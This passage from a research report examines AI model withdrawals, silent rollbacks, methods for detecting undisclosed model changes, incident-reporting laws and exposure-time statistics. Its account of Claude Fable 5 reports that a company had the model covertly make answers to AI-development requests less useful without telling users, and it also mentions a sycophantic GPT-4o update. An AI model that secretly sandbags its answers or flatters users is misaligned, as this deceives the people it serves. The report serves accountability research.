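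| | Withdrawals | On list A | On list B | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the news | 50 | 35 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Not in the news | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 30 | 18 |

The lists are the same length as before, but the expected overlap has risen from 12 to 18. Neither compiler copied from the other, but both relied on news and so found the same prominent cases. The estimate is now 40 × 30 / 18 ≈ 67, a third below the true total. It implies that the two lists missed about 15 withdrawals, when they actually missed 48.

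The MIT AI Incident Tracker is an extreme case because it takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. If all 30 entries on list B came from list A, the formula would give 40 × 30 / 30 = 40, as if nothing were missing.

Calculating the two groups separately removes the error in principle. For withdrawals in the news, 35 × 25 / 17.5 gives 50, and for the rest, 5 × 5 / 0.5 also gives 50. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) divides its incidents into groups in a similar way and estimates the missing deaths as well as the missing incidents. But the overlap between real lists must be a whole number. Among cases outside the news it will usually be zero or one, and the formula can't give an estimate when it is zero.

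A better remedy is to use a second list that doesn't depend on the press, such as one compiled from release notes and service status pages. Its overlap with a news-based list would be more informative, although companies may still issue both a release note and a press statement for prominent cases.

The estimate misses withdrawals that had no chance of appearing on either list, whichever lists are used. If the example also included 50 withdrawals that no company announced and no user noticed, the true total would rise to 150, but list A would still have 40 entries, list B would still have 30, and the overlap would be unchanged. The formula would therefore give the same estimate as before.

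## Silent rollbacks and undisclosed fixes

A silent rollback is a reversal or fix that a company makes without any public notice identifying the defect. A company can easily withdraw a hosted model without outsiders noticing, because the model runs on the company's own servers. Users see only the model's name and its answers, so if engineers restore last week's version overnight, different answers may be the only change users can see.

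### What a company can change on its servers

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into three layers. Changes to the model include further training and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Changes to the surrounding system include new hidden instructions, new safety filters, and new rules for routing requests between versions. Changes at the surface include differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface that developers' programs use.

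The public name can stay the same through these changes because some names are aliases for whichever version the company currently recommends. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while moving it through ten documented releases.

Developers who want stability can usually request a model version that won't change, but the service can still change even if the model file stays the same. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had become worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model file never changed and that he saw nowhere drift could happen (quoted in Willison, 2024). A year later, bugs in the software that serves Claude did make its answers worse.

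Changelogs are of limited use for finding changes in model behaviour. Eight of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined had one, but the changelogs covered launches and prices much more reliably than behaviour changes, and only two providers flagged safety-relevant changes to existing models. No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. One person scored the providers, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

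### Never announced, unexplained, or explained late

Changes that companies never announce are hard to document, and the best evidence comes from outsiders who monitor models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by one company, and found 37 suspected changes in a little over four months. For example, the outputs of Hermes 4 405B on the cloud company Nebius shifted three times between August and October 2025.

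The researchers had asked several companies about suspected changes earlier that summer. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Someone compiling a dataset of withdrawals therefore has approximate dates for these events, but no identified defect, no stated reason, and no confirmation that any company withdrew anything.

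Companies announce other fixes without explaining them. On 10 January 2026, Anthropic began investigating errors in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that accepts very long inputs. According to its status entry, *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026), the company identified the issue within half an hour, implemented a fix 16 minutes later, and closed the incident at 15:41 UTC. The entry doesn't explain the issue or the fix, so readers can't tell whether engineers rolled back a faulty update or, for example, restarted some servers. An OpenAI status entry has five updates, from "investigating" to "resolved", none of which describes the fault.

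A company may also explain a fix weeks afterwards, as Anthropic did in September 2025.

### Anthropic's three bugs

On 17 September 2025, Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, which describes three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. According to the postmortem, the first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming long-input version. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic divided work among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later.

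The share of requests understates how many people the bug reached. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were much less affected. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

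The second bug, a server misconfiguration on 25 August, gave high probabilities to tokens (words or parts of words) that should rarely appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors.

The third bug was the hardest to find. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next token and chooses from a shortlist of likely ones. Parts of this calculation used different levels of numerical precision and could rank different tokens first, so the most likely token sometimes dropped off the shortlist. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden a deeper fault in the shortlisting step. Anthropic removed the workaround on 26 August because it believed it had fixed the cause. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

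| Bug | Models affected | How Anthropic ended it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | Corrected the routing, from 4 September | Repair |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reversed the change, 2 September | Rollback |
| Faulty shortlist | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed the change, from 4 September, then used a more exact method | Rollback |

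The last column depends on treating a model and its serving software as one version. Someone compiling the dataset more strictly could classify all three fixes as repairs, since the models themselves stayed in use.

Before the postmortem, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status page entry dated 9 September, described two resolved bugs, the misrouting and the faulty shortlist. It did not mention the corrupted output, although a week earlier Anthropic had reversed the change that caused it. A researcher relying on the status page would not have learned of this rollback until the postmortem appeared 15 days later.

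Anthropic gave several reasons for its slow diagnosis. Its evaluations did not show the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the problem first looked like normal variation. When complaints rose on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's server change.

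In the postmortem, Anthropic also denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check that from the postmortem, and its dates and percentages all come from the company too. *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, by Willison, quotes Anthropic's statement that it doesn't typically share this much technical detail. Most bugs of this kind will therefore have a less detailed public record.

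### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later Anthropic had to explain another run of complaints, this time about Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It restored the higher default on 7 April.
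- On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a hidden instruction to keep answers short. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of evaluations had found a 3% drop on one of them.

The first and third fixes reversed changes, and the second was a repair. Anthropic had explained the March default to users in an in-program message, so that change was not silent. The post mentions no notice to users about the other two changes when they were introduced.

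Anthropic had tested the short-answer instruction for weeks without seeing a drop in performance. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. If a company can take weeks to find a fault in its own product, outsiders have little chance of identifying the cause from the model's answers alone.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

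Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. One paragraph of the card described limits on requests for help developing advanced AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful without telling the user. Users who made restricted requests about cybersecurity or biology, by contrast, saw a notice that a weaker model was taking over.

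Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that hiding them avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms. AI researchers objected strongly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access in an underhand way, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the practice "secret sabotage".

By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but it kept the restriction itself. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought dropping the restriction entirely would have been much better.

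This was a policy reversal, not a defect fix. Anthropic had designed the limits and described them in the system card, and the complaints were about that design, not a malfunction. The company changed its decision about telling users. Many unpopular product decisions would count as defects if the term covered any behavior worse than users could reasonably expect, such as a tool neither helping nor openly refusing. The episode also fails the removal test, because both the model and the restriction stayed in place. Coders should keep it separate from the government order that took Fable 5 offline two days later.

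### Repeated prompts and statistical tests

The simplest way to detect a silent change is to ask a model the same questions at intervals. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. They also measured how often a version disagreed with itself when asked again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives these rates as 2.8% and 7.0%. Without such a baseline, an auditor can mistake randomness for a change. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the 2023 study compared explicitly different versions, so it did not test whether a supposedly fixed version had changed.

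In Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024, an auditor collects outputs from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. A third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the trusted copy, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026).

Later methods are more sensitive or cheaper, though each needs something different:

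- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is better at detecting a quantized substitute, but the auditor must have full access to a reference copy, so it suits open-weight models.
- The 2025 method by Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x" and reads the probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. Checking a model every hour this way would cost about $0.14 a year, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the gateway OpenRouter supplied the probabilities.
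- Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five simple multiple-choice prompts and 250 requests per audit. They report high detection rates when one of 16 models secretly replaces another, at a cost of under five cents.

### One test, step by step

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects model changes using only the text that a service returns. The method sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model should always output the highest-scoring token. For some prompts, two tokens are practically tied, and tiny numerical differences on the servers decide which one appears. Even a small change to the model is likely to break the tie.

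The test works as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of these prompts 50 times and record the share of each answer.
3. Later, send each prompt three more times.
4. For each prompt, add up the differences between the old and new shares and halve the total. This gives the total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common).
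5. Average the five distances and compare the result with a threshold.

Suppose a model originally answered a prompt with A half the time and B half the time. If a change to the model makes it always choose one of them, all three new answers will be the same, and the distance will be (|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|) / 2 = 0.5.

An unchanged model can also give three identical answers by chance, with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, so a single prompt would cause a false alarm a quarter of the time. Otherwise its answers split two to one and the distance is about 0.17. But the average distance over five such prompts reaches 0.5 only if each prompt gets three identical answers, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, if the prompts are independent.

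The researchers tested the method on nine small open models that they had deliberately altered. It achieved an AUC of 0.9, which means a randomly chosen altered model scored higher than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. For models altered by a single step of further training, the AUC was 0.87. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. At that cost, the best version of Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of only 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. AUC does not measure what share of changes an auditor would catch at a particular threshold. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the leading commercial models.

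The researchers also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. A public changelog directly confirmed one of the eight. In that case, the hosting company Together AI had replaced an old 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by redirecting its requests to a different model with 14 billion parameters, and there was no sign of a defect.

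### What a detected change leaves open

A shift in a model's outputs shows roughly when something changed but not why. The company may have blocked a jailbreak, installed a better version, quantized the model to save money, or moved it to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 method can't distinguish an infrastructure change from a model update. Miao and colleagues found that altered settings could trigger their test even when the model hadn't changed.

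The choice of prompt also affects which changes an auditor can see. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a small model against its quantized version. A sign of the substitution appeared in 42% of requests with one prompt but only 6% with another.

Some changes would escape these tests. Sending only the letter "x" would not have triggered Fable 5's hidden limits, which applied to requests about AI development. Monitoring Anthropic's API would not have revealed the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, because they did not affect the API. Providers can also make monitoring harder, intentionally or not. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token tests there. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

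Questions about a specific behaviour are more informative. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), models decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. All the models favoured founders from elite universities. A year later, a model with the same name still favoured them, but their advantage was about four-fifths of its original size. An auditor can tell from this that the bias shrank, but not whether the company tried to reduce it.

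A return to earlier outputs would be a better clue to a rollback. If outputs shift on one date and match the original sample again four days later, the company has probably restored the old version or settings. That wouldn't show that the version in between was defective, since the company might have just finished a trial. Unexplained changes therefore belong on a separate list, and a compiler can move them to the main one if the company later explains them.

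### Silent fixes in software

Software developers have long fixed security flaws silently, often on purpose. *Fixseeker* (2025) explains that disclosure guidelines recommend not mentioning security in the note that accompanies a code change. This gives developers time to distribute the fix before attackers learn of the flaw.

*VFDelta* (2024) describes a flaw that the security company Qihoo 360 reported to the Apache software project. Apache fixed it on 24 November 2022 without mentioning security, and the flaw appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database on 13 December. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) describes six flaws that became public an average of 756 days after the patch, which suggests silent fixing.

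Researchers can look for these fixes because open-source code is public. *Fixseeker* learns what security fixes look like from 11,900 known examples. The task is still hard. In a test that kept events in chronological order, *VFDelta* scored 0.199 on a measure that combines missed fixes and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The best earlier method scored 0.121.

Part of this approach also works for open-weight models. Anyone can compare two published weight files to see whether they differ, and the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents. An auditor who records the hash can later confirm that the files are identical. However, while a changed line of code may show that a programmer added a missing check, an auditor can't tell from billions of slightly different numbers which behaviour the developer wanted to correct.

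Users also can't tell from a public weight file which version of a model a host is serving. Of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring study, 34 affected open-weight models. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosts, Together AI, published the numerical precision of each model. Some altered copies don't work at all. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines this problem in public model registries.

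Failing to disclose a fix is especially harmful to people who run their own copies of a model. A company can deliver a fix to all users of a hosted model at once, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so it has to tell them that a corrected version exists. If it replaces the file without explanation, some will keep using the faulty version because they have no reason to download the model again.

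### What companies must report

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require companies to report certain incidents, but not every fix. The table shows these requirements as of December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | What the company must report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, and possible corrective measures | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
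| EU AI Act, Article 73 | With the high-risk rules, which the 2026 amendments postponed to December 2027 at the earliest | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

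The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines for the first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. SB 53 normally allows 15 days, and the RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

The reporting thresholds are high. Mengesha and colleagues describe the two state laws as covering only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers. Article 55 had applied for three days when Anthropic's first bug appeared in August 2025, but poor answers and stray Thai characters would almost certainly not count as a serious incident. Mengesha and colleagues also found that none of these laws requires companies' individual reports to be published, although California's emergency office must produce an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

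Article 20 of the EU AI Act is the closest equivalent to a product-recall duty. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the businesses that distribute or use it. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must tell the authorities what was wrong and what it did about it. Article 20 is among the postponed rules, and it will cover a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as high-risk.

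*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes China among the jurisdictions with reporting mandates because companies there must report illegal content to the government. Mengesha and colleagues leave China out, presumably because they count only rules specific to AI incidents.

Rules about changes to a model are vaguer. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one, but returning to last week's version would probably not trigger this requirement. Abraham and Bucknall note that EU rules also use terms such as "material change" without specifying which changes in behaviour qualify. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training and does not address many changes to filters or hidden instructions.

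### Reasons for silence, and the replies

Companies change their services constantly, and few users would read a notice about every server setting, but a company that announces only the important changes has to judge which ones matter before it knows their effects. OpenAI did not announce the faulty GPT-4o update, which it later rolled back, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Abraham and Bucknall propose logging every change to hidden instructions, filters and routing, and requiring fuller documentation or a new evaluation when behaviour shifts by more than a set amount. Developers could search such a log after something went wrong. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies might still tune a model to stay below the threshold on the official test questions.

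Security is a better reason for secrecy, because a detailed notice about a blocked jailbreak could help someone find a variation that still works, on the same model or a competitor's. With ordinary software, secrecy also protects people who have not yet installed the patch. This mostly doesn't apply to a hosted model, because the company can update every user at once. The company could therefore publish the dates and the general type of defect immediately and hold back the technical details for a few months.

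Companies may also fear that a frank report will lead to fines or lawsuits. Wei and Heim found that systems designed both to share safety lessons and to punish companies are rare, because the threat of punishment discourages voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems may be needed, such as a confidential one for learning and one that lets the public trigger an investigation. A confidential system could help engineers avoid each other's mistakes, but it would not add entries to a public list of withdrawals unless someone published at least a summary of each case.

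Companies that already publish their faults may have less to gain from hiding the rest. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024), a study of flaws in phone chips, makes this argument about Qualcomm and Samsung, which had disclosed hundreds of flaws they found themselves, some severe. The study still lists silent patches as a gap in its data. The same reasoning gives some grounds for trusting an AI company that has long published detailed postmortems, but it can't show that the company's record is complete.

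## Measuring exposure time before withdrawal

Exposure time runs from when a defect first reaches users until its removal. Researchers can work it out from the dates in a company's explanation of the fault. These explanations usually include some dates, but few AI withdrawals have precise ones at both ends. Cloudflare's suspension of the GLM-5.3 model in September 2026 comes close, and the company also counted the faulty responses.

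### The leak at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, hosts AI models for other businesses on a service called Workers AI. On 27 August 2026 it launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which it ran with an open-source program called SGLang. Over the next 13 days, some customers who sent very long prompts received answers containing data from other customers' requests.

The leaked data came from the model's KV cache. A language model calculates numbers called keys and values for each token of a prompt and stores them in this cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new word it writes. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* that Cloudflare used one group of processors to read the prompt and fill the cache, and another to write the answer using the cache. Programs like SGLang usually leave old data in the cache until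 new data overwrites it, because this is faster than erasing it.

Cloudflare had set the model to accept up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the first group of processors had room for only 681,280. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) reports that Cloudflare knew about this mismatch before launch but assumed SGLang would reject longer prompts with an error message. Its tests checked status codes and streaming but not whether the answers were correct.

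SGLang marked the longer prompts as rejected and replaced them with a one-token placeholder. But a later check tested only whether a request had finished, so the rejected requests went ahead. The first group of processors then wrote a single page of memory, while the second read every page reserved for the full prompt. The other pages still held pieces of earlier requests. The customer received a fluent answer and the usual success code.

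Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the problem late on 8 September. The next day Cloudflare reproduced the leak within 25 minutes of declaring an incident and made the model private at 14:00 UTC. It corrected the memory setting, installed a patched version of SGLang, and reopened the model at 19:40. The rest of Workers AI stayed available, so this counts as a paused feature.

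Cloudflare found 155 affected responses and no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug deliberately. On its status page that day, it reported only "increased errors". It published its full explanation, *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), on 26 October, alongside a post by the SGLang team. Cornelißen notes that Cloudflare does not say in its post whether it told the affected customers. If it didn't, they had no way of knowing for almost seven weeks. But the delay gave SGLang's developers time to release fixes for everyone else who runs the program.

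### Seven dates for each record

A record needs seven dates to support the different measurements that researchers may want.

| Date | Entry for GLM-5.3 on Workers AI |
|---|---|
| Defect introduced | 27 August, with the undersized memory; the SGLang bug is older |
| First user exposed | 27 August or later |
| Developer aware | Of the mismatch, before launch; of the leak, 8–9 September |
| First public report | 6 July for the SGLang bug; 26 October for the leak |
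| Withdrawal announced | 26 October |
| Withdrawal complete | 9 September, 14:00 UTC |
| Service restored | 9 September, 19:40 UTC |

The July date comes from Cornelißen, who found that another SGLang user had publicly reported the same bug seven weeks before Cloudflare launched the model. That user described it as garbage output and did not mention a leak.

Depending on which dates a researcher chooses, the same case lasted less than a day or more than two months.

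| From | To | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evron's report, 8 September | Model made private | Less than a day | Speed of the company's response |
| Launch, 27 August | Model made private | 13 days | Exposure time |
| Launch, 27 August | Full explanation, 26 October | 60 days | Wait for a public explanation |
| SGLang bug report, 6 July | Model made private | 65 days | Time since the first public warning |

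All four figures are correct, so a company could truthfully say that it acted within a day while a critic said it took 60 days. *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu* (Baba Aissa, 2026) gives almost two weeks, which matches the exposure time.

Even the 13 days are an upper estimate, because a leak required a prompt of more than 681,280 tokens, and the first such prompt may have arrived some days after launch. For most defects, the launch date is the best available substitute for the date of first exposure, but it should be recorded as a substitute. Trials before launch cause the opposite error. Some ChatGPT users received the sycophantic GPT-4o update in an A/B test before its rollout began on 24 April 2025, so counting from that day slightly understates their exposure.

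The restoration date does not affect exposure time, but it shows how long users went without the product. If a company never announces a return, later documents can give a latest possible date. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a status entry from 24 August, mentions errors on Claude Fable 5, so the model must have been back in service by then. Anthropic had announced that it would start restoring access on 1 July, so a researcher with only the status entry could have dated the return 54 days too late.

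### Seven withdrawals compared

The table applies the same definition to seven withdrawals. For Tay and Galactica, the exposure times are the ones that O'Brien and colleagues give.

| Withdrawal | Reached users | Removed | Exposure time | Users or uses affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay | March 2016 | Within a day | 16 hours | Unknown |
| Meta's Galactica | 2022 | Three days later | 3 days | Unknown |
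| Gemini's images of people | February 2024 | Within days | Days, from an unclear start | Unknown |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April | About 5 days | Unknown; ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users |
| Instagram tagging in Muse Image | 7 July 2026 | 10 July | 3 days | Unknown |
| Google Earth's image feature | 30 July 2026 | 31 July | Less than a day | Unknown |
| GLM-5.3 on Workers AI | 27 August 2026 | 9 September | 13 days | 155 responses |

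The entry for Gemini relies on Shah's *Ship It, Then Apologize*, an essay on hasty AI releases. Google's image generator had produced racially diverse pictures of the US Founding Fathers and of German soldiers from the Nazi era. Shah writes that Google pulled the generator "within days after it produced" the pictures, which could mean days after the launch or days after the pictures appeared. Dates in secondary sources also need checking. The essay, published in June 2026, places the GPT-4o rollback "earlier this year", but it happened in 2025.

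Google Earth's feature let people zoom in on a real place and type what they wanted to see there. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (NPR, 2026) reports that journalists, human rights advocates and analysts objected because fake satellite pictures could spread disinformation. A day after the launch, Google said it had seen people sharing images that appeared to violate its policies. The company called the removal "rolling back" the feature, but *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google plans to bring it back with stricter safeguards, so this report classifies the feature as paused.

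Whole days are too coarse for measuring short exposures. Counting calendar dates gives the Google Earth feature an exposure time of one day, but Bonifacic (2026) says in *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* that people had less than a day to use it. Anyone compiling the dataset should record the hour and time zone where possible. The hour matters less for GLM-5.3, where not knowing the launch hour changes the result by at most one day in 13.

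Exposure and repair times can differ greatly. Google quickly stopped Gemini from generating people, but according to Shah the fix took months. Cloudflare's defect lasted almost two weeks, and the model was then offline for less than six hours. Once someone has found it, a fault in a memory setting is much easier to correct than how a model depicts historical figures.

The defect that was hardest to see had the longest exposure in the table. Two of the Claude Code faults that Anthropic explained in April 2026 fit the same pattern. The lower reasoning setting lasted 34 days, and the bug that deleted old reasoning lasted 15. However, these are only a few well-documented cases, all of which have ended.

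### Defects that nobody has removed

A list of withdrawals contains only defects that a company removed. A defect that the company has left live for three years has no removal date, so it is not on the list. The longest-lived defects are therefore the most likely to be missing, and average exposure times calculated from the list are too short.

Suppose ten defects reach users and a researcher follows each for 90 days. Companies remove six of them, after 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 30 days. The other four are still live on day 90. For the six removed defects alone, the median exposure time is 3.5 days and the mean is about 8.3 days.

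Statisticians call the four remaining observations censored because the researcher knows that each defect lasted at least 90 days but not its total duration. Dropping these observations makes exposure look too short, and so does treating the defects as if they ended on day 90.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses both defects that were removed and defects that had not been removed when observation ended. For each day on which a company removes a defect, the researcher calculates the share of defects still under observation that survived the day, and multiplies the running survival estimate by that share.

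| Day | Live before the removal | Share that survives the day | Estimated share still live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.4 |

The median is the first day on which the estimate falls to 0.5 or below. That is day 10, almost three times the median for the removed defects alone. The mean increases even more. Within the 90-day window, the ten defects were live for a total of 50 + 4 × 90 = 410 days, an average of 41 days each. The full average must be higher because four defects were still live when the window ended.

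In this example a simple count would give the same shares, because the researcher followed every surviving defect for the same 90 days. The multiplication matters when follow-up times differ. Suppose one of the four live defects reached users only five days before the study ended. It counts as live on days 1 to 4 and then drops out of the calculation, because the researcher doesn't know what happened to it after the study ended. That leaves five defects under observation on day 10. When the company removes one of these, the estimate becomes 0.6 × 4/5 = 0.48.

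Medical researchers use this method for recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* measures the time from when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device for sale to the device's first recall. Devices without a recall by 31 December 2024 are censored on that date. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* covers devices from 2008 to 2017 and estimates that 12.6% of those cleared through the FDA's quicker 510(k) route were recalled within nine years. The figure was 32.0% for devices that went through the stricter premarket approval, probably because that route is for the riskiest products.

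Data on removed items alone can be misleading, as AI-enabled medical devices show. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 such devices, with a median of 1.2 years between approval and recall. That median doesn't show how long a typical AI device lasts before a recall, because it excludes the more than 95% of devices that had not been recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* avoids this problem by applying the Kaplan-Meier method to all the cleared devices.

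The main difficulty with AI withdrawals is finding the defects that are still live. Incident trackers list some, since many entries describe a fault that the company never removed. A researcher could also follow every release from its launch and treat those without a withdrawal as censored. This is closer to what the medical studies do, but it measures how long releases go without a withdrawal, not how long defects last.

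Neither approach covers defects that nobody has discovered. Retirements are another problem. Researchers would usually censor a model on the day the company retires it, which assumes it was no more likely to be withdrawn later than the models that stayed in use. If companies quietly retire their more troublesome models early, the estimate will be wrong. A researcher can check how much this matters by repeating the calculation with retirements counted as withdrawals.

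### Counting users as well as days

Even an accurate exposure time is a weak measure of harm. A defect that reaches a hundred million people for a day can do more damage than one that reaches a hundred people for a year. A better measure multiplies three numbers:

exposure = daily users × days × share of uses affected

If each person uses the product about once a day, the result is roughly the number of times users encountered the defect. For products that people use many times a day, the calculation should use the number of daily uses instead of daily users. Here are two invented cases.

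| | Short mass release | Long niche release |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Days | 2 | 200 |
| Share of uses affected | 1% | 5% |
| Affected uses | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |

The mass release produced ten times as many affected uses as the niche one, even though the niche defect lasted 100 times as long. This ranking depends heavily on the share of uses affected. If the mass release's defect had appeared in only 0.05% of uses, it would have affected 100,000 uses, half the niche figure. That share is usually the hardest of the three numbers for outsiders to find, and even companies may have to estimate it.

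The share of requests affected can also change while the defect is live. Anthropic's misrouting bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days before the share rose to a peak of 16%. If traffic was steady, those 24 days produced about as many misrouted requests as 29 hours at the peak. In such cases, a researcher should calculate exposure for each period separately and add the results.

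Cloudflare counted 155 responses, which makes the multiplication unnecessary. The number of people harmed may differ from that count, because the main victims of a leak are the customers whose data appeared in someone else's answer, and one answer could contain data from several of them. A 13-day exposure can therefore involve very few uses, while the GPT-4o update lasted less than half as long and almost certainly affected far more conversations.

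Severity still needs its own column, since one leaked legal document may matter more than a thousand overly flattering answers.

### Time to recall in other industries

Researchers have studied why some dangerous toys, cars and drugs stay on the market longer than others. Several studies found that companies took longer to act on the more serious problems.

Hora, Bapuji and Roth analysed 528 US toy recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008, measuring the time from a toy's first sale to its recall. strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall* summarises the results. In 62% of cases, the firm recalled the toy before anyone had reported an injury or damage. These preventive recalls came about 750 days after the first sale, 150 days later than recalls that followed harm. The researchers suspected that firms were delaying to protect their market value. The difference may also have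 a more innocent explanation, since a company can learn from an injury about a defect that it might otherwise take months to find.

Design flaws, such as small magnets that a child could pry loose and swallow, accounted for 76% of the recalls. These recalls took about 130 days longer than those for manufacturing faults such as lead paint. Toy companies also took much longer to recall products than retailers, which are closer to the customers.

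A later study covered 833 toy recalls by 445 firms from 1988 to 2018. In *Parents should do research on toy recalls before buying Christmas gifts*, co-author Muralidharan writes that recalls for serious hazards often took longer than recalls for minor ones. According to MacEwan University (2021), where Muralidharan works, the delay in severe cases was longer for design defects, expensive toys and firms that had made recalls before. Muralidharan suggests that these firms may be more reluctant to start another serious recall because they know what one costs.

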